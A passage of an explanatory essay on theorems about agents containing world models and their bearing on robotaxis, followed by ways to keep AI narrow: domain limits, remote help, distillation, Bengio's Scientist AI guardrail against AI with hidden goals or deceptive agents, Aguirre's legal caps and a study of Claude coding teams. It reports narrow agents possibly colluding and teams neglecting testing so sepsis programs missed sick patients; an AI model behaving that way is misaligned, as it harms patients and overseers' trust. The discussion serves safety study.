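The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or can handle longer goals. If the goals are long enough, the error is small even when the agent fails often. For example, if an agent achieves goals of depth 5,001 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), an observer can still recover a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.03.

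This proof also relies on finding the point where an agent's choice switches. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and a robot must choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then open the door at most k times in 25 pushes, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. The button it presses shows which goal it thinks is easier. The door opens six times or fewer with probability 0.34 and seven times or fewer with probability 0.51, so a perfect robot presses blue when k is 6 and red when k is 7. The observer divides 7, the value at which the choice switches, by 25 and estimates the door's probability of opening as 0.28. Each push counts as two steps and the button as one, so these goals have a depth of 2 × 25 + 1 = 51.

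A short-sighted agent gives no such information. If its goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, it only needs to pick the action most likely to work. It can know that braking prevents a collision more often than swerving without knowing whether their success rates are 99 and 98 per cent or 30 and 5 per cent. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the best policy is compatible with every possible value of P.

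Whether driving counts as short-sighted is debatable. Automatic emergency braking nearly does, but crossing a busy junction and choosing a lane for a turn half a mile ahead both require several steps in the right order.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities by asking the agents either-or questions, using a simpler procedure than the one in the proof. The table gives the average error for some of the combinations they tried. For comparison, when an action has five possible results, their probabilities average 0.2.

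| Maximum depth of the questions | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer questions reduced the error until they had extracted nearly everything the agent knew, and after that only more experience reduced it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still worked because their average performance was good.

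This is good evidence that the extraction method, which uses only an agent's choices, tolerates imperfect agents. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces world models, because the researchers had built a model into each agent and had it plan with that model.

### Rare events

The bound is weakest for the rare events that matter most in driving. If n = 51 and δ = 0.1, then (n − 1)(1 − δ) = 45. When P is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, which is a fairly useful limit. When P is 0.001, the limit is √(0.001998/45), or about 0.0067. That is nearly seven times P, so the recovered model could treat the event as impossible or as almost eight times as likely as it is.

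For example, suppose the stiff door also jams once in a thousand pushes, and the robot faces the same kind of choice about jams. In 25 pushes there is a 97.5 per cent chance of no jam. A robot that thinks jams are impossible will choose the same buttons as one that knows the true rate. For these goals, a perfect robot makes the same choices at any rate below about 2.7 per cent.

Longer goals help, but the length required grows in proportion to how rare the event is. With δ still at 0.1, the limit on the error shrinks to the size of P at a depth of about 2,200 when P is 0.001, and about 22 million when P is one in ten million. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with an imperfect record or a limited horizon needs only a fairly sparse model of the more common transitions. The theorem therefore does little to support the argument that the long tail requires a car to model thousands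 of rare events.

The 2024 theorem handles rare disasters better because its scores can reflect how bad an outcome is. If driving into deep water scores −999 instead of −9, and the water is deep with probability 0.003, driving on has an expected score of 0.997 − 2.997 = −2. A car that ignores the danger has a regret of 2, so any δ below 2 rules it out. But scores in this example span 1,000 points, so δ must be less than 0.2 per cent of the range. A regret bound guarantees knowledge of a rare disaster only if the bound is very small compared with the harm. People do hold cars to standards of that kind, but nobody can confirm that a car meets such a bound in every altered environment.

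### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. But cars can't see behind parked vans, and many learned policies choose some actions at random. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the agent randomises, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise the agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing about what it knew. Randomising also lowers the guaranteed accuracy. At a depth of 51 with δ = 0.1, the error bound for P = 0.5 rises from about 0.105 to 0.19.

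The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which would seem to make a map of little use. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require finding one's way around. After its first action, the agent has unlimited time to move at random until it reaches the right state. Its only intelligent decision is the first one, where it judges which of two events is more likely. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell.

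Two changes that would make the set-up more realistic could therefore undo the result. If goals concern what the agent observes and every state looks the same to it, the best agent doesn't need to know the true probabilities. If slow success counts for less, moving at random is no longer the best strategy, which Cifuentes thinks might make the theorem false. The first change doesn't fit passengers, who care about reaching the real address, but the second does, because their time is limited.

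Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be less general than Richens and colleagues had assumed. For an agent that doesn't randomise, choices between two sequences of steps are enough, such as opening the door once or failing to open it 25 times running. The error then falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n. This brings the theorem a little closer to narrow systems, although these goals are still unlike a taxi passenger's.

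### From the theorems to a robotaxi

None of these proofs quite describes a car.

| | 2024 theorem | 2025 theorem | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | One | Many | One kind, with many destinations |
| Changes to the environment | All local interventions, announced to the agent | None | Many, mostly unannounced |
| Do actions change what happens next? | Not in ways that affect the score | Yes | Yes |
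| What the agent sees | Possibly only part | Everything, or only part in Cifuentes's version | Only part |
| Possible situations | A finite set | A finite set, each reachable from every other | Nobody can list them, and some are irreversible |

The last row shows the most serious mismatch, because no finite set covers an open environment. The 2025 proof also requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but a car that has hit someone can't go back to before the collision and try the junction another 24 times. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, but people change their behaviour once they learn how robotaxis react.

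These gaps don't suggest that a car could manage with less knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect their theorem to extend to tasks in which actions affect the environment, and Richens and colleagues think more realistic environments would probably be more demanding. Both expectations are plausible, but neither is part of the proofs.

Comparing the theorems also shows that an agent with a narrow purpose may still need extensive knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a town's roads are often wet and busy at the same time. A model that correctly predicts both from one minute to the next is enough to pursue any goal there. But if the council covers the roads to keep them dry, the model may not be enough to predict whether traffic will fall, because the wet roads may not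 have been causing the traffic. A single-purpose robotaxi that has to cope with such changes would in this respect need to know more than a general agent whose world never changed.

How much more the car must know depends on which changes we expect it to handle. The 2024 theorem applies to systems that perform well after every local intervention on every relevant variable, including some that will never happen, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. Richens and Everitt expect a system that handles fewer changes to have a less complete model. They don't say which changes matter for driving, and nobody could list them all for a street.

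A regret bound also requires more than safety. At the flooded dip, a car that always stops never scores below zero, and it needs no information about rain. It fails a tight regret bound only because it misses a point each time the water is shallow enough to cross. The car can have a larger δ and a less accurate model if passengers will accept some unnecessary stops, but not if it must get through nearly everything a good human driver would.

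### Having a model and using it

Both theorems prove that an agent's choices contain information, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the agent need not use it for planning. In principle, a huge table could list the right button for every question about the door. Someone reading the table could work out that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time, but an agent using it would only be looking up answers. Zhu describes this difference as one between a policy, which predicts which action to take, and a dynamics model, which predicts what an action will lead to. Both can come from the same joint distribution of actions and observations.

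Looking inside a network can provide better evidence that it uses the information it holds. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Li and colleagues (2022) of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training. So the network used its information about the board, although it had learned only to predict moves, not to win.

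The proofs don't support the claim that reliability requires goal-directed planning, because they start with systems that already pursue goals competently. The agent in the 2024 theorem changes its choices when their consequences change, which is how Kenton and colleagues define goal-directedness. Neither proof covers whether the agent's goals outlast the task or whether it would resist attempts to change them.

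Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that robots could behave intelligently without internal models. It is a good answer for agents that must achieve many long goals, but it doesn't apply to an early Roomba, which had only one goal. Driving is somewhere between the two. Engineers who already give their cars explicit predictive models don't much need the proof. The result matters more for end-to-end networks with no separate predictor, since it suggests that a capable enough one would contain a world model anyway.

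Engineers could use the proofs' method to measure how much knowledge such a network contains. In a simulator, they could raise the probability of deep water, a hidden pedestrian or a returning police officer in small steps and record the probability at which the car's choice switches. If the choice never switched, the car would either lack the relevant knowledge or fail to act on it.

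## 2025–2026: ways to keep a competent system narrow

Richens and Everitt expect that a system facing fewer kinds of change can work with a less complete causal model. Engineers can therefore sometimes make a car reliable by reducing the knowledge it needs, or by keeping some of that knowledge outside the car, instead of giving it more.

### Shrinking the world

Better software makes a self-driving car less likely to fail in the situations it meets, while restricting its operational design domain (the conditions in which it may drive) makes difficult situations less frequent. If freeways account for 10 per cent of a fleet's miles and 40 per cent of its failures, withdrawing from them, as Waymo has done, leaves 60 per cent of the failures over 90 per cent of the miles. Failures per mile fall by a third with no change to the software.

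Detailed maps remove a different kind of novelty. Before carrying passengers, a company can survey each street and record its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car doesn't have to work out the layout of a complicated junction while driving through it, and differences from the map are easier to detect. But maps go out of date. If one junction in 10,000 changes each day, a city with 5,000 junctions has a change every two days on average, and the first car to arrive has the wrong map. Lane closures, which have caused Waymo so much trouble, may have begun only an hour before a car arrives.

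Companies also have to define a domain in terms they can name, such as road type, speed limit and rainfall, so the definition can't exclude surprises that nobody has named. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stranded Waymo's cars on streets where they were allowed to drive. Rain can also start halfway through a trip, so even a car restricted to dry roads needs some way of coping with wet ones. The owner of a mine can ban pedestrians, but a city can't do that without taking its streets away from the people who use them. Each restriction also loses the company passengers, and lifting it to win them back exposes the cars again to the surprises it prevented.

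### Stopping and asking

When a car meets a surprise inside its domain, it can stop or ask a person for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey had asked seven companies how often their remote staff help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

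Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive over four million miles a week. That is 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and the staff were always busy, they could answer a request about every three miles. The true rate may be far lower, but it can't be worked out from the staffing figures. In its letter to Markey, published with Aurora's, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before a person answers, and that requests per mile have fallen, but it gave no numbers for either claim.

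Remote staff respond too slowly to help in emergencies. Waymo's assistants take seconds to answer, and a car at 25 mph travels 11 metres every second. Waymo says its cars avoid collisions on their own and can reject the assistants' advice. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly, but only at up to 10 mph.

The other companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this, because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can easily reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but it often requests help because it can't interpret a situation, and then it is much less able to check the answer.

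Both fallbacks and remote help depend on the car detecting that it has a problem. Suppose a car encounters a scene it can't handle once every 1,000 miles and detects 99 per cent of these scenes. It would then miss one every 100,000 miles on average.

1. Over a million miles it meets 1,000 hard scenes and recognises 990 of them.
2. It fails to recognise the other ten, or one every 100,000 miles. Even a perfect fallback and perfect remote staff make no difference to these ten, because the car uses neither.
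3. If one in ten of them injures someone, they cause one injury crash per million miles. That is more than the 0.7 or so that Waymo's cars have from all causes.

Raising recognition to 99.9 per cent would cut unrecognised scenes to one every million miles. The simplest way to do this is to make the car request help more readily, but then it also requests help with scenes it could have handled. Suppose the car evaluates 100 ordinary scenes per mile and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Over four million miles, that produces 400,000 needless requests, or 34 for each hour of an assistant's time. At 30 seconds each, they take up 17 minutes of each hour. If the car wrongly flags one scene in a hundred, each assistant gets 340 needless requests an hour and can't keep up.

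One common way to detect novelty is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This fails when they have all learned the same mistake, such as driving into an empty lane despite cones across its entrance. Novelty is also an unreliable sign of danger. A detector may flag a harmless bus because it has a new advertisement on its side, and miss floodwater because it looks much like an ordinary wet road. Telling which differences matter takes some of the broad knowledge that the fallback was supposed to make unnecessary.

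### Borrowing from a general model

A company can use a general model to train a smaller one, then put only the smaller model in the car. Waymo uses this method, called distillation, to fit its models into its cars. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss narrow agents, such as driving systems, that developers make by distilling a general model or limiting the training data. They think these agents might be safe to operate if their limits make a loss of control unlikely enough, but warn that some risk remains and that narrow agents could collude.

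How much the copy keeps depends on the scenes it practises on. Let p(x) be the share of training examples that show scene x, and D(x) a measure of how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. Training tries to reduce the average disagreement,

L = Σ p(x) · D(x).

Suppose one example in a million shows a burning vehicle. The student gets these badly wrong, with D = 2, while D averages 0.01 on everything else. Fires then contribute only 0.000002 to L. A 1 per cent improvement on ordinary scenes lowers L by 0.0001, which is 50 times as much as matching the teacher perfectly on fires. A student with limited capacity will therefore tend to lose the teacher's competence on rare events first, although those events were the main reason for using a general teacher.

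Engineers can correct this by training the student on many more fires. The teacher can help by searching recordings for strange scenes and describing others that no car has encountered. The student's training then covers whatever the teacher can find or describe, which is probably much more than the engineers could list, but the student may still do badly on anything else.

Distillation can also leave the student model with unwanted skills. A new network trained only on driving scenes, and able to output only a path, has little chance to learn to write an email. Developers can be less sure that a student lacks such skills if it began as a smaller general model, since Michaud and colleagues found unwanted skills hard to remove.

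The general model that teaches the narrow one still exists, usually in a data centre. This is safer in some ways, because its owner can guard a few copies instead of thousands, and the model doesn't need any power to act to label road scenes. But someone has to build it, so a society that gets reliable cars this way also has general AI, and a car company without a general model has to depend on a company that has one.

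### Prediction without goals

Bengio's larger proposal, Scientist AI, would make the general model itself safer by giving it broad knowledge but no goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and enough ways to act, so removing any one of these prevents most of the danger. Their standard for having no goals is strict. An image classifier trained only to match its data meets it, but one trained with errors on one category counted double does not, because that weighting gives it a preference.

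Ordinary language models learn by continuing text written by people, who have goals and sometimes lie. The training data for Scientist AI would instead record that a particular engineer wrote "the bridge is safe", and the system would separately estimate whether the bridge is safe. It would also average over competing theories. Suppose two theories explain the smoke ahead equally well, but one gives a 20 per cent chance of harm from driving past and the other gives none. Scientist AI would put the chance at 10 per cent, whereas a system that settled on the second theory would put it at zero.

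A predictor like this could act as a guardrail by checking what another AI proposes to do. The version in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. If p is the probability of harm from the action and p₀ the probability of harm without it, the system withholds approval when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α,

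where α is a threshold that people choose. In the smoke example, p is 0.1. If stopping has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, the left-hand side is about 2.4, so a threshold of 1 would block the car from driving past. On a level crossing with a train coming, stopping might be 90 per cent likely to cause harm and driving on 5 per cent. The left-hand side is then about −5.1, and the car may go. A rule that only looked at the risk of driving on might have told it to stop on the tracks.

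The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the factor by which training could increase the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. They argue for both expectations but have not measured either number in a working system.

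*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, announced a proof as a safety case. The proof covers harm from hidden goals but explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those mistakes matter most for a robotaxi, which can drive into a flood because of one bad estimate, without any hidden goal. The proof therefore addresses alignment risk and gives little reason to expect better driving.

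Bengio wants Scientist AI, when used as a guardrail, to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't outwit it. Koopman's checker, by contrast, is simple but can overrule a complicated system. A simple checker seems better suited to a car, which has to brake within a fraction of a second and doesn't try to outwit its checker. Bengio's guardrail would be more useful for slower decisions, or for checking an AI that might deceive people.

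The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two main objections. First, if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. Second, observation alone often can't show what causes what, so an AI that never acts will fall behind rivals that can experiment. A commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on this would only be indexing human knowledge. That seems too harsh, because the training data would include the results of other people's experiments, which can separate causes from coincidences. The second objection is stronger for questions nobody has tested.

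Bengio expects people to want more than predictions. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely would turn it into an agent. The whole system would then be goal-directed, but people could read its goal in the question instead of searching for it inside a network. It is uncertain whether anyone will build a full-scale version. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model to compete with the best would cost billions. Bengio thought the leading companies were too busy competing with each other to try a different method.

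### Limits set by law

In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should stop companies from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three, which he calls "Tool AI", if people can control them. A purpose-built driverless car, for example, is autonomous and good at its job but not general. He proposes four measures:

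1. Companies report how much computation they use to train and run AI.
2. Governments set hard caps on both amounts.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties face *strict liability*, which means they pay for any harm whether or not they were careless. More limited systems get a safe harbour from this rule.
4. The most dangerous systems need extensive proof of safety before anyone builds or releases them, while specialised ones face lighter rules.

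This gives companies a reason to look for narrow solutions when a general agent would be easier, though it doesn't help a car handle a flood. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both stay narrow. If only one builds a general agent, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both do, they compete away most of the profit and earn 1 each. Each company earns more by building the agent whatever its rival does, so both build one and earn 1 instead of 3. Now suppose strict liability adds an expected cost of 3 to building an agent. A company that builds one then earns 2 if its rival stays narrow and loses 2 if its rival builds one too. Staying narrow would earn it 3 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it is now better off staying narrow in both.

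Liability works this way only if courts can reach every competitor and a company can pay for the harm it causes. A foreign rival may be out of reach, and a company that causes a large enough disaster will go bankrupt. Aguirre recognises the pressure from competition, describing companies that pursue a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output and countries that fear a rival will gain a military advantage. He thinks they misjudge their own interests, because a general AI would take power from whoever built it. A government that disagrees, or expects its rival to disagree, still has a reason to keep developing one.

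Aguirre argues that governments could enforce limits on computation through hardware, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips and they could be required to build the limits in. This is an advantage over regulating ordinary software, which anyone can copy. But computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that now requires 32 times a fixed cap would fit under it in five years. A cap would also apply equally to a huge weather model and a general agent of the same size.

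Distilled systems would be hard to classify under these rules. Waymo's car is autonomous, the model used to train it is general, and a company could own both while claiming that neither has all three properties. A regulator would have to decide whether to judge the programs separately or together. If it judged them separately, companies could avoid the rules by dividing a general agent into parts.

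### Teams of bounded agents

Drexler's proposal of comprehensive AI services deliberately divides work in this way to keep each part safe. But safe agents don't necessarily make a safe team, as the Gradient Institute (2025) warned in a report on multi-agent systems. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder.

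One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. Treating only 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and money.

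The teams' programs missed more sick patients than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different job, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

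Teams seem to have done worse on the sepsis job mainly because of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news job, the same differences consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

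The researchers tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how each affected the sepsis job.

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| Agents review each part, with or without safety instructions | Didn't close the gap |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole | Didn't close the gap |
| Coders report safety concerns to the manager | Didn't close the gap |
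| Manager writes a safety document first | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
| One coder becomes safety lead for the whole program | Worked with three of the five models |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Reliably matched a single agent |

Giving responsibility to one agent often worked, but giving it to everyone failed. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a similar result in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. Two agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and a larger group has to choose one member to decide. The proof concerns who could be blamed for an outcome, so it doesn't predict how agents will behave. The safety document worked differently from the lead. It didn't increase testing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious.

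The experiments only partly test Drexler's idea, because every agent was a general model with a narrow assignment. They still expose a difficulty with bounded services, since the coders often stayed within their assignments even when they saw harm that a single agent would have fixed. People usually want agents to stay within their assignments, because an agent that goes further can cause harm of its own, and Drexler relies on such limits for safety. The safety lead succeeded with fewer limits. It was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, which made it much like the overseer that Ngo thought a system of services would need. Because its responsibility covered a single project, it needed broad authority but no goal that outlasted the job.
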